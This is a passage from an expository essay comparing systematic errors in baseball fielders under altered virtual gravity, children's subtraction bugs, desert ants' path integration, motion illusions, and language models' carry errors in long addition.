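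The model predicts the landing point from this time and the ball's speed toward the fielder and to the side, which it also estimates from visual angles. It then divides the fielder's distance to that point by the time left to get the speed the fielder needs. The simulated fielder accelerates toward that speed and repeats the estimate throughout the run.

Someone who used this formula with Earth's gravity would make a predictable mistake when gravity was 10% stronger. The ball leaves faster, so the formula gives 3.85 seconds for a flight that lasts 3.5 seconds. The ball approaches at about 11.4 m/s, so the person would expect it to land about 4 m too deep and would stay too far back.

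OAC has no such bias, because the place from which the tangent rises steadily stays the same when gravity changes. Stronger gravity only makes the optical acceleration larger everywhere else, so the fielder should respond sooner whether the ball will land in front or behind. The predictions of the two accounts therefore differ only for balls that land in front.

| With stronger gravity | Ball landing in front | Ball landing behind |
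| --- | --- | --- |
| OAC | runs in sooner | runs back sooner |
| Prediction that assumes Earth's gravity | runs in later | runs back sooner |
| Participants | ran in later | ran back sooner |

Gravity clearly affected the direction in which participants were heading before the ball disappeared, F(2,20) = 64.42. F is the ratio of the variation between gravity conditions to the leftover variation, and would be close to 1 if gravity made no difference. When the ball was landing in front, stronger gravity made participants' paths bow out further before they turned in. The table, the discussion and the rest of the results agree on this. One sentence in the paper, which mentions "larger gravities producing less convex paths", seems to contradict it, but probably describes the output of the OAC simulation.

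Aguado and López-Moliner then compared two simulated fielders, one using their predictive model and one using generalized OAC. They fitted six parameters of each to the average paths under normal gravity. The predictive fielder had a seventh parameter, *w*, for how heavily it weighted Earth's gravity against the gravity in the simulation:

g = w · g(Earth) + (1 − w) · g(simulated)

The best fit was *w* = 0.192, so Earth's gravity made up about a fifth of the mixture. With strong gravity, the mixture's estimate at launch is about 0.06 seconds too long for a 3.5-second flight, which puts the expected landing point about 0.7 m too deep.

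The predictive fielder accounted for 98% of the variation in participants' average velocity, both sideways and in depth. The OAC fielder accounted for 94% sideways and 96% in depth. The direction of the gravity effect for balls in front is better evidence than these figures, which are close together. The seventh parameter might have given the predictive fielder an unfair advantage, so Aguado and López-Moliner also refitted the OAC fielder to the altered gravities, first with two free parameters and then with more, but it still didn't reproduce the pattern.

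The participants' systematic errors are therefore evidence that they predicted the ball's flight using a stored value for gravity. Under normal gravity the stored value is correct and the errors disappear. Aguado and López-Moliner reconcile their result with Fink's by saying that, without altered gravity, their model is nearly indistinguishable from generalized OAC.

This only partly reconciles the findings, because Fink's team did alter the ball's vertical motion, and Aguado and López-Moliner don't report running their model on those flights. If Fink's players were recalculating with normal gravity, they should have turned the right way but misjudged the depth, like the recalculating fielder in the doubled-gravity example.

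### Doubts about the stored constant

The sample had only eleven people, although each made about 900 runs. Aguado and López-Moliner fitted their simulated fielders to paths averaged over all the participants, so the weight of 0.192 might describe a mixture of people who predicted and people who didn't. The task was also easy by an outfielder's standards, since covering 3 m in 3.5 seconds takes only a slow walk. With feedback, participants might have adjusted to the new gravity and stopped making the errors that revealed their strategy.

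It is also unclear whether the stored value came from lifelong experience of Earth's gravity or from the session itself. The three gravities in the experiment average exactly 9.81 m/s², so both explanations predict the same errors. A session with a different average gravity would separate them.

The errors in the button presses were in the direction the theory predicts, but not of the predicted size. Participants overestimated the time left when gravity was strong, as expected if they partly assumed Earth's gravity. But the 95% confidence interval for the timing data excluded the weight of 0.192 from the running data and included 0.5. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on prior knowledge once they can no longer see the ball. This is plausible, but if the weight can change with the task, the theory predicts only the direction of people's errors. The timing task is also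 weak evidence about how people run, because anyone who times the return of an invisible ball has to predict.

Ball size provides a further test. Someone who assumes a diameter of 22 cm when the ball is 10% larger will underestimate both its distance and the time left before it arrives by about 9%. The button presses showed an effect in this direction, but size barely affected the running paths (F(2,20) = 2.99, p = 0.083). Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that participants judged the ball's distance with both eyes, or correctly assumed that it always started from the same distance. In either case, they would not have needed an assumed diameter while running.

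Fielders could also use a learned association instead of a calculation. For instance, a fielder who backed away from fast-rising balls would also hang back under strong gravity. However, the ball's upward speed varied with flight time as well as gravity, and in this experiment it did not correlate with landing position. This is evidence against the simplest rule of this type, but not against one that combines several cues.

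The virtual balls flew without air resistance, which may have put OAC at a disadvantage. In *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (2012) re-examined an earlier claim that fielders start running before they could have detected any optical acceleration. Assuming perfectly parabolic flight, they calculated that the acceleration became detectable before the fielder started running in only 48% of trials. This rose to 78% when they included air resistance, because drag makes the acceleration detectable earlier. A person who relies on OAC outdoors might therefore have to wait longer for the cue in virtual reality, and might use something else in the meantime.

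Even if the result holds despite these doubts, it does not support the traditional view that a fielder calculates the landing point, runs there and waits. In Aguado and López-Moliner's model, the fielder watches the ball and updates the estimate throughout the run. The model's formula is exact only at launch or when the ball is going to land level with the fielder, but the model also uses it at other times, much like a heuristic. OAC, which researchers usually call the heuristic, leads the fielder to the ball under any gravity, as long as the fielder can run fast enough to follow it.

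In Zhao's thesis, an internal model has to imitate the physical process, and a stored constant such as gravity or the ball's diameter is only a calibration. By that definition, a person could make every error that Aguado and López-Moliner found without having an internal model. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "internal model" means, but experiments still have to determine whether a fielder's path depends on an assumed value of gravity.

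### Knowing that a ball is out of reach

Fielders can often tell that they won't reach a ball, and OAC does not obviously explain how. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, argue that this requires no prediction, because a fielder who is running at full speed and still can't cancel the error can perceive from this that the ball is uncatchable.

*When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with six people who had long experience of ball sports. A machine 20 m away fired tennis balls straight toward them, and they called "no" as soon as they realised they could not make the catch. Across the 218 calls analysed, participants were moving at an average of 46.4% of their top speed when they called, and sometimes they were standing still. They had exceeded 90% of their top speed before only two of these calls. They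 never called "no" for a ball they went on to catch.

Postma and colleagues conclude that OAC cannot explain these judgments. Its cue shows which way to adjust but not how much faster the fielder needs to run, because the elevation angle contains no information about distance. A ball 1 m up and 1 m away appears at 45 degrees, and so does one 10 m up and 10 m away.

Their argument is right for balls launched from unknown distances, but in this experiment the distance was always 20 m. For a fielder standing still *D* metres from the launch, and without air resistance, the acceleration of tan α at launch is

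g(R − D) / D²

where *R* is the distance at which the ball lands. When *D* is fixed, this acceleration is proportional to how far from the fielder the ball will land. Over 96 throws, a participant could have learned how large an acceleration usually meant a hopeless ball, without predicting where any ball would land.

Moving the machine would show whether a participant had learned such a rule. A ball that lands 10 m short produces an initial acceleration of −0.25 per second squared for a fielder 20 m from the machine, but only −0.11 for one 30 m away. A participant who had learned the rule at 20 m would therefore be too slow to give up on short balls at 30 m. Someone who judged the landing point correctly would not make that mistake, though they might still use OAC to run for the balls within reach.

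## Children's subtraction, desert ants and motion illusions: three sources of systematic error

Arithmetic errors are useful for testing a proposed procedure, because a wrong answer contains several digits and the procedure has to account for all of them. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton used this to diagnose pupils' mistakes in written arithmetic. They started from the correct procedure, made a small change to it, and checked whether the altered version gave the same wrong answers as the pupil.

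Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that he was answering at random. When the digits in a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the units digit. For 2975 + 1828 he got 3191, because 5 + 8 gave him 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 gave 1 and 2 + 1 gave 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher saw only the final answer, so she or he assumed the boy had trouble with word problems too. The boy made the same mistake in multiplication, where he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote down the 4. His errors were predictable to the digit, unlike the carry errors that Bie and colleagues counted in language models, which look like random slips.

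### Choosing problems that separate two bugs

The best-known subtraction bug is smaller-from-larger, in which the pupil takes the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, whichever is on top. For 52 − 17, this gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4, so the pupil writes 45 instead of 35.

A pupil with a different bug, who borrows ten for the units column but forgets to reduce the tens, also writes 45, since 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. If the top digit is *t* and the larger bottom digit is *b*, the first pupil writes *b* − *t* and the second writes 10 + *t* − *b*. These are equal whenever *b* is 5 more than *t*, so a test made up of such columns could not distinguish the two pupils. Changing 52 to 53 would separate them.

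| Procedure | 52 − 17 | 53 − 17 | 365 − 109 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 35 | 36 | 256 |
| Smaller-from-larger | 45 | 44 | 264 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 45 | 46 | 266 |
| Always borrows from the leftmost column | 35 | 36 | 166 |

The last row shows a bug that Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call Always-Borrow-Left. It never causes an error on a two-column problem, because there the leftmost column is also the one next to the units. Brown and VanLehn suggest that a pupil who has practised borrowing only on two-column problems cannot tell whether the teacher meant to borrow from the leftmost column or from the column next to the units.

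Always-Borrow-Left and smaller-from-larger both give correct answers on a limited range of problems, so they would also count as heuristics. Brown and VanLehn treat them as bugs because nearly all the systematic errors they found were small departures from the correct procedure. For a pupil who has always subtracted this way, "bug" and "heuristic" describe the same behaviour, so the pupil's answers cannot show which label is better.

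### How many pupils the bugs explain, and for how long

Brown and VanLehn accepted a diagnosis only if the bug reproduced the answers to an entire test. This makes a chance match unlikely but leaves many pupils undiagnosed. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that computer programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have had no stable procedure. *Evaluating the Characteristics of Diagnostic Items* (Vermeulen and colleagues, 2020) notes that lapses of attention and poor knowledge of number facts also cause subtraction errors.

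Alternatively, the programs' lists of bugs may have been incomplete. Brown and VanLehn had recorded 89 subtraction bugs by the end of 1979. In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, they call their catalogue "ad hoc (by design!)" because they had described the bugs in the most flexible language they could find. A more recent system, described in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, infers the faulty procedure from the pupil's answers instead of looking it up, and its developers tested it on about 300 pupils.

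In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn tried to derive the bugs from a few principles. They removed a rule from a correct subtraction procedure and let a program run what was left until it got stuck. The program then applied a simple repair, such as skipping the step, swapping the two digits or moving one column to the left. For instance, a pupil who hasn't learned to borrow gets stuck at 2 − 7, and swapping the digits produces the smaller-from-larger bug.

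This generated 33 procedures. One was correct, 21 were known bugs, 10 had not yet been seen in any pupil, and one borrowed perfectly but stopped after the units column, which Brown and VanLehn thought too absurd for any child to use. The theory therefore missed 68 of the 89 known bugs. However, only 16 of the 21 bugs it did generate had been seen in pupils by September 1979, and the other five were seen by December. Those five are better evidence for the theory than the total, because it had generated them before anyone observed them.

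Brown and VanLehn could have extended their theory to cover 43 bugs by adding nine conditions that trigger a repair. But they had chosen those conditions to fit the data, and the enlarged theory generated about 180 procedures. They left the conditions out because a theory so easy to adjust could have fitted almost any catalogue of bugs.

A pupil could also have one consistent bug on a test and a different one a few days later, which Brown and VanLehn call bug migration. In 403 − 128, for example, the pupil needs to borrow from a zero, and the right answer is 275. One repair is to leave the zero unchanged and continue as if the borrow had been made, which gives 285. Another is to skip the zero and borrow from the 4, which gives 185 because the pupil has to borrow from the same digit again for the tens column. The same gap in what a pupil has learned may produce 285 on one test and 185 on the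 next, which makes the pupil look erratic.

Other pupils kept a bug for months, and a few switched repairs in the middle of a test. In 1980 the evidence that bugs replace one another, called bug migration, was mostly anecdotal. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, reports that his 1982 study confirmed that this happens over short periods. When a pupil gives a different wrong answer on a second attempt, a tester therefore has to check whether both answers come from repairs of the same missing step before treating the change as a slip.

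Brown and VanLehn also expected pupils to pause when they first made a repair, and hoped such pauses would show that the theory's steps matched the pupils' own. But they said in advance that finding no pauses would not overturn the theory, so this prediction could support the theory more easily than count against it.

### The homeward error of desert ants

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for food on Tunisian salt pans, often over several hundred metres, and then heads back towards its nest in a nearly straight line whose direction is easy to measure. It navigates by path integration, using its own movements to keep a running estimate of the nest's direction and distance. According to *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, the ant takes its heading from the sky and its distance from its steps.

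An exact path integrator needs only two running totals. For each step of length *s* in compass direction θ, it adds *s* cos θ to one and *s* sin θ to the other, and the totals give its position relative to the nest.

In 1988 Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner tested whether the ants do this. They trained ants to walk from the nest through a 10 m channel and then a 5 m channel to reach food, and varied the turn between the channels from 0 to 180 degrees. They then released the ants on a distant test field and recorded which way they headed. *Egocentric Path Integration Models and their Application to Desert Arthropods* (Merkle, Rost and Alt, 2006) reports that the ants turned too far on leaving the second channel, by an amount that depended on the angle between the channels.

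Müller and Wehner concluded that the ants were not adding up their steps exactly but keeping a kind of running average of direction. Suppose the ant's estimate puts it at distance *l* from the nest in direction φ, and its next step, of length 1, differs from φ by an angle δ. Their rule changes the estimate as follows, with angles in degrees and δ between 0 and 180:

new φ = φ + k · δ · (180 − δ) · (180 + δ) / l

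new l = l + 1 − δ/90

The constant *k* is about 0.00004. A plain average of all the headings so far would move φ by δ/(*l* + 1). That fails when the ant walks straight back towards the nest (δ = 180), because the average direction shifts but the true one doesn't. The factor (180 − δ) prevents this shift because it is zero when δ is 180. For small angles, the rule moves φ by about 1.3δ/*l*, where exact trigonometry gives δ/*l*, so the rule puts too much weight on the latest heading.

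After a 90-degree turn, an ant at the end of the second channel is 10 m forward of the nest and 5 m to the side. Its true direction from the nest is 26.6 degrees from the first channel, but the rule gives 36.9 degrees, an error of about 10 degrees. The table shows the error for other turns and the errors predicted by two rival accounts, both of which Merkle and colleagues fitted to the same experiment.

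| Turn between channels | Averaging rule | Fading memory | Turn judged 13% too small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 3° | 3° | 3° |
| 60° | 6° | 6° | 6° |
| 90° | 10° | 10° | 9° |
| 120° | 16° | 16° | 15° |
| 150° | 22° | 23° | 25° |
| 180° | 0° | 0° | 44° |

In the fading-memory account, the ant adds up its steps correctly but gradually forgets the earlier ones. By the time it reaches the food, the 5 m leg counts as if it were 7.5 m relative to the 10 m leg. In the misjudged-turn account, the ant remembers everything but underestimates how far it turned. For turns up to about 150 degrees, all three accounts fit the experiment well. The 180-degree turn rules out the simple version of the misjudged-turn account, because real ants head home correctly after it, but it does not distinguish the averaging rule from fading memory.

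A straight channel does distinguish the two explanations. The averaging rule produces no error on a straight walk, because δ is always zero, while an ant with a fading memory should underestimate the distance. Sommer and Wehner (2004), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, trained ants to find food at different distances along a straight channel and then released them in a parallel one. The ants stopped short and began searching for the nest, and the shortfall grew with distance. This favours fading memory, but the shortfall was smaller than the turning errors would predict. By the formula that Merkle and colleagues use, a memory that fades fast enough to explain those errors would reduce a 50 m walk to 17 m, whereas the ants in the straight channel behaved as if 50 m were about 38 m.

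Vickerstaff and Cheung (2012), in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?*, found the same conflict with a slightly different calculation, in which the memory also fades on the way home. They needed a forgetting rate almost eleven times as high for the two-channel experiment as for the straight one. Merkle and colleagues conclude that part of the error probably arises at the turn, so the ants may be making more than one kind of error.

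They also simulated 1,000 irregular foraging walks of 20 m to find where the accounts' predictions differ. With the averaging rule or fading memory, the ant ends up furthest from the nest when its left and right turns cancel out. An ant that underestimates its turns misses by the most when most of them go the same way. Measuring complete homeward walks and searches could therefore test the misjudged-turn account again, this time on natural routes.

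Some differences between models never show up in such measurements. Vickerstaff and Cheung proved that an ant with a fading memory makes exactly the same errors, apart from any effects of noise, whether it stores the nest's position as distances along compass directions or as distances "ahead" and "to the left", so the likelihood ratio between these versions is 1 for every possible walk. Evidence to tell them apart has to come from elsewhere, such as the brain. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* presents a circuit model consistent with the known anatomy of a region of the insect brain. Its calculation is equivalent to the two running totals of an exact path integrator. This makes exact integration with a bias added somewhere else more plausible, though fitting the anatomy doesn't prove that the ant's brain works that way.

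### An error that may help the ant

All the accounts so far treat the bias as a fault in the ant's estimate, but Vickerstaff and Cheung point out that the estimate could be exact and the ant might not follow it. The Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* shows that this is possible. In some conditions it walks only about half the distance to where the nest should be before it starts to search, yet it covers the full distance in a channel that hides the surrounding landmarks. Its estimate of distance is evidently better than its behaviour in the open suggests.

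A biased course might help the ant find its nest. In the 90-degree example, the ant's path crosses the line of the first channel about 3.3 m short of the nest, on ground it walked over on the way out. Merkle and colleagues suggest that an ant that ends up in front of its nest avoids overshooting and may recognise features it has just passed. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, similarly suggest that the error may help ants find the nest when they combine it with landmarks.

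Ants do seem to go off course on purpose when heading to a known feeder. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* describes earlier research in which ants took an indirect course and approached the feeder upwind. The length of the upwind approach depended on how far they had to travel, and the researchers interpreted this as compensation for uncertainty.

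The case for treating the ants' homeward bias as a strategy is weaker. Müller and Wehner released their ants on an unfamiliar field that had no features from the outbound route, so the experiment could not show a benefit from the bias. If the bias is a strategy, it should also change with the ant's uncertainty or with the landmarks around the nest, whereas under the averaging rule it depends only on the shape of the route. The two explanations are also compatible, since an approximate rule could persist because its errors do little harm on natural routes, or even help, without the bias being a separate strategy.

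### A biased answer from a correct calculation

People also make systematic errors when watching moving patterns. For example, faint stripes usually seem to move more slowly than bold ones at the same speed. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002), by Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson, derives this and several other illusions from a calculation with no faulty step. The calculation assumes that the visual system's measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. An observer who starts from these assumptions and applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining prior expectations with new evidence, will be biased towards slow speeds.

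Suppose the observer's prior for an object's velocity is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σp, and the measurement *m* has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate is

v = m · σp² / (σp² + σ²)

Suppose σp is 3 degrees of visual angle per second and the measurement is 6. For a bold pattern with σ = 1, the estimate is 6 × 9/10 = 5.4. For a faint one with σ = 3, it is 6 × 9/18 = 3. The faint pattern appears to move at little more than half the speed of the bold one, although the measurement is the same.

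If velocities in the world follow this prior, the observer is right to reduce the estimate. For the faint pattern, doing so gives an average squared error of 4.5, compared with 9 for taking each measurement at face value. The observer is wrong about this object because it is faster than most. By contrast, the fielders in virtual reality partly relied on an assumption of normal gravity that the experimenters had made false.

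The calculation also explains errors of direction. A straight edge seen through a small window shows only its movement at right angles to itself, so many combinations of speed and direction fit what the observer sees. When a thin, faint rhombus moves horizontally, its edges are nearly parallel and leave almost the same combinations open. The slow prior favours the slowest of these, whose direction is nearly at right angles to the edges, so people see the rhombus move diagonally. A fat rhombus has edges at very different angles, which narrow down the direction much better, so people see it move horizontally. Earlier researchers had proposed separate rules for different cases, such as averaging the motions of the edges or finding the motion consistent with all of them. Weiss and colleagues got both results from one calculation by changing the shape and contrast.

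A modeller can choose a prior that produces the known illusions, so a good fit to them does not establish that people have this prior. In *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* (2006), Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli therefore estimated the prior from both the bias and the variability of people's speed judgments. Noisier measurements should make judgments less consistent and more biased, so bias and variability together constrain the prior. The prior they recovered favoured slow speeds. In *Changing expectations about speed alters perceived motion direction* (2011), Grigorios Sotiropoulos, Aaron Seitz and Peggy Seriès gave people repeated experience of fast motion. The participants' perception of direction then shifted as it would if their prior for slow speeds had weakened, which is harder to explain as a fixed limit of the eye.

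However, Peter Thompson, Kevin Brooks and Stephen Hammett reported evidence against this account in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* (2006). They found that low-contrast patterns can appear faster than high-contrast ones when the motion is fast. The formula above cannot produce this effect, because more noise always reduces the estimate when the prior is centred on zero. They favoured an explanation in which the visual system compares the responses of differently tuned motion detectors, and contrast affects those responses unequally. The slow prior may still account for many errors at lower speeds, but it does not fully explain how people judge speed.

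### What repetition, new items and noise can separate

Repeating a problem helps distinguish a pupil's slip from a bug, but repeating an ant's route cannot distinguish an averaging rule from a fading memory, because both produce the same average error every time. New problems and new routes have been more useful. The subtraction diagnosis is the most secure of the three, at least for pupils whose answers it reproduces across the whole test, because the tester can write new problems on which the remaining candidate bugs give different digits. For the ants, tests with a 180-degree turn and a straight channel gave evidence against simple versions of both accounts, but no remaining account explains all the results.

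Changing the amount of noise tests whether the system allows for its own uncertainty. A pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug might make more slips on a faintly printed test, but the bug would still give 45 for 52 − 17. An observer whose prior favours slow speeds should become more biased as the image gets fainter. The illusions that Weiss and colleagues modelled follow this pattern, although the exceptions at high speed weaken the case for that particular prior.

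The same kind of test might help with the ants. Vickerstaff and Cheung raise the possibility that random errors in an otherwise exact path integrator bias the ant's heading. If so, making the ant's view of the sky less reliable should increase the average error, while under the averaging rule it should mainly increase the scatter.

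## The wrong digits in language models' long sums and products

A pupil's wrong answer in subtraction often shows which step went wrong. Researchers can study a language model's wrong sums in the same way, with many more digits to explain when the sums are long. When the model must reply with only the answer, its errors probably come from carries, because it writes the leading digit first and carries from the lower digits can change that digit.

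Bie and colleagues gave seven models the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They used 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers in a sum the same length. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

### Shifted numbers and misjudged carries

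Two types of error accounted for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model's answer starts with the same digits as the sum it would get if one number were shifted left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so Bie and colleagues counted any answer starting with 567900 as a misalignment. They required the first six digits to match and allowed shifts of up to ten places either way. At most 20 of about a million possible openings qualify, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

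A close-carry error occurs just left of a column whose total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10. In 147 + 255, the tens column is 4 + 5 plus 1 carried from the units, which makes 10. A model that misses the resulting carry starts its answer with 3 instead of 4. The opposite error is to carry from a column that totals only 9, such as answering 699 instead of 599 to 354 + 245. Bie and colleagues classified each answer by its leftmost wrong digit, which is also the first wrong digit the model wrote.

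Together, the two types cover 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. Chance would not produce so many close carries, because only about one column in ten of a random sum totals 9, and about one in ten totals 10. A digit that was too large by 1 at a random place would therefore count as a close carry only about a tenth of the time.

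The two types of error suggest different causes. If an answer matches the sum of numbers shifted one place out of line, five of the six matching digits come from columns that the model added correctly, including the carries, so the model added well but misaligned the numbers. In a close-carry error, the numbers are aligned but the carry is wrong. The argument for misalignment is weaker for large shifts, because with a shift of more than six places a model could match all six digits by copying the start of one number.

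### Digits in groups of three

GPT-5 did better on long sums when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of those lengths leave no short token at the end. The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 follow the same three-digit pattern. GPT-4o's tokenizer also groups digits in threes, and Bie and colleagues inferred from Anthropic's token-counting tool that Claude's does too. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, show no such pattern.

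The size of the shifts also suggests a link to tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which matches the number of digits in a full token for each model.

A procedure that worked on individual digits should not be more accurate at 60 digits than at 59. The pattern therefore comes from how the tokenizer splits the numbers, not from how the model adds them. But tokenization doesn't fully explain the misalignment errors, since the models that read single digits made more of them overall. Both numbers in each sum also had the same length, so the tokenizer split them in the same places, and it is unclear why a short token at the end of each would make them harder to line up.

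Changing the tokens gives more direct evidence. Bie and colleagues cite an experiment in which Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse improved GPT-4's addition by inserting separators that made the tokenizer group digits from the right.

### Slips at the difficult columns

The formula for independent slips, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies here with *p* as the chance of misjudging one close carry and *n* as the number of close carries in the sum. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15.

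Many explanations predict that accuracy falls with length, so Bie and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. If a model has the same probability *p* of making a mistake at each close carry, it should get exactly *i* of them right before its first mistake with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. With *p* = 0.05, the first mistake would come at the first close carry in 5% of sums and at the fifteenth in 2.4%. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before it failed. The prediction fitted Gemma 3 27B well and the other models less closely. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

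This suggests that carry errors are largely independent of one another, but they could still follow a fixed rule. For example, a model might always fail at a close carry when the next few digits to the right form certain combinations. In sums with random digits, those combinations would appear almost independently of one another, so the first mistakes would follow nearly the same pattern as random errors, even though they could be predicted from the rule.

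Repeating a sum might not reveal the difference, because a model set to always choose the most probable token will normally repeat its mistake. A better test is to sort the errors by the digits to the right of the column.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, sorted errors in this way for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They used a quantity called the carry potential, Φ, which is the total of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column:

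Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum for the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the numbers formed by the digits to the right add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so Φ is 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

In their noisy quantization model, the network estimates Φ with a random error and rounds the estimate down to get the carry. The error has a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

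P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, and the second covers those that reach the next one. With σ = 0.05, the carry from 1.51 is safe, because the estimate would have to be wrong by almost ten standard deviations. If Φ were 1.02, the model would miss the carry 34% of the time.

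For 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, Qwen3-4B gave 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The first wrong digit is a 9 that should be an 8. The digits to the right of that column add up to 899,060, so Φ was 0.90 and nothing should have carried into it. The formula gives about a 2% chance of an error there, so this mistake was fairly unlikely under Wen and colleagues' model. It also falls just outside the definition of a close carry, because the next column totals 8.

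Across all the sums, errors were rare when Φ was midway between whole numbers and much more common when it was close to a whole number. With σ fitted at about 0.05, the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. It accounted for at least 70% in two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT. The noise σ rose to 0.12 when Qwen3-4B added four numbers and to 0.25 when it added five. At 0.25, even a column with a potential of 1.5 would produce a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

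Without the noise, rounding Φ down would give the right carry in every sum, so noisy quantization is better described as an exact procedure carried out imprecisely than as a heuristic. Unlike the school method, it does not compute the carries one column at a time.

Wen and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. On a set of cases where half of the model's digits were wrong, one probe picked the exact column sum from 28 possibilities 89% of the time. Even if all of this probe's errors were on the wrong digits, it would have identified the column sum for almost four-fifths of those digits.

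They then read the column sum with one probe and Φ with another, and used both readings to check each digit. The column sum plus the carry should end in the digit the model wrote. They replaced the digit if no carry compatible with the estimated Φ, give or take 0.1, made this true. This corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged, which raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% of digits. In a variant of the check, accuracy rose to 96.0% with the true carry and the probe's column sum, but only to 90.5% with the true column sum and the probe's carry. The carry therefore seems to be the less reliable part of the model's calculation.

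A probe learns from labelled examples and may do some of the arithmetic itself, so it can detect information that the network doesn't use. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by shifting the network's activity along the direction that seemed to represent the carry. In four illustrative cases the shift changed the output digit, and a smaller shift was enough when Φ was near a whole number.

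### Looking one column ahead

A heuristic could also explain the same errors. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models predict each carry from only the next column to the right. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units digits are. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which the heuristic doesn't use. Baeumel and colleagues assumed that the first digit of the answer is then a random choice between 3 and 4.

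They calculated that this heuristic would get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two three-digit numbers, because only one of the 19 possible digit sums, 9, is ambiguous and half of the guesses are right. The observed accuracies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, were between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the 19 digit sums are not equally common. Two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, so the heuristic should get only about 95% right, and three of the four observed accuracies are higher.

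Five smaller sets of 100 sums each were more informative. When the tens digits were enough to determine the carry into the hundreds, both models got the first digit right 99% or 100% of the time. When the tens digits added up to 9, accuracy dropped to 77% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma if there was a carry from the units, as in 246 + 155, and to 71% and 86% if there wasn't, as in 256 + 142. The heuristic predicts a drop in these cases, but random guessing would have given 50%, so the models must have had some information about the units or a better way of guessing.

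Llama-3-8B made no first-digit errors on either of the difficult sets. It writes three digits as a single token, so it produces the whole answer to such a sum at once. Baeumel and colleagues also gave it six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply when a carry had to travel from the tens through the hundreds, as in 111382 + 111634. Tokenization thus moved the difficulty to a different digit.

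### Sums on which the three accounts disagree

Close-carry errors fit all three accounts: slips in the school method, a noisy estimate of Φ, and a one-column lookahead. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9 gives the column to its left a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.0, and a total of 10 gives it one between 1.0 and 1.1. Sorting errors by column total, as Bie and colleagues did, is therefore the same as rounding Φ down to one decimal place, which is too coarse to distinguish a slip from a noisy estimate.

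The difference appears when the potential is 0.90 in one sum and 0.99 in another. In 350 + 240, the last two digits add up to 90, and in 354 + 245 they add up to 99. The tens digits add up to 9 in both, and nothing carries into the hundreds. In 349 + 249, the tens digits add up to 8, but a carry from the units brings the column total to 9 and the potential to 0.98. The table shows how often each procedure would get the first digit wrong if slips occur at 2% of close carries and σ is 0.05.

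| Procedure | 350 + 240 | 354 + 245 | 349 + 249 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School method with slips | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| One-column lookahead with guessing | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Noisy estimate of Φ | 2% | 42% | 34% |

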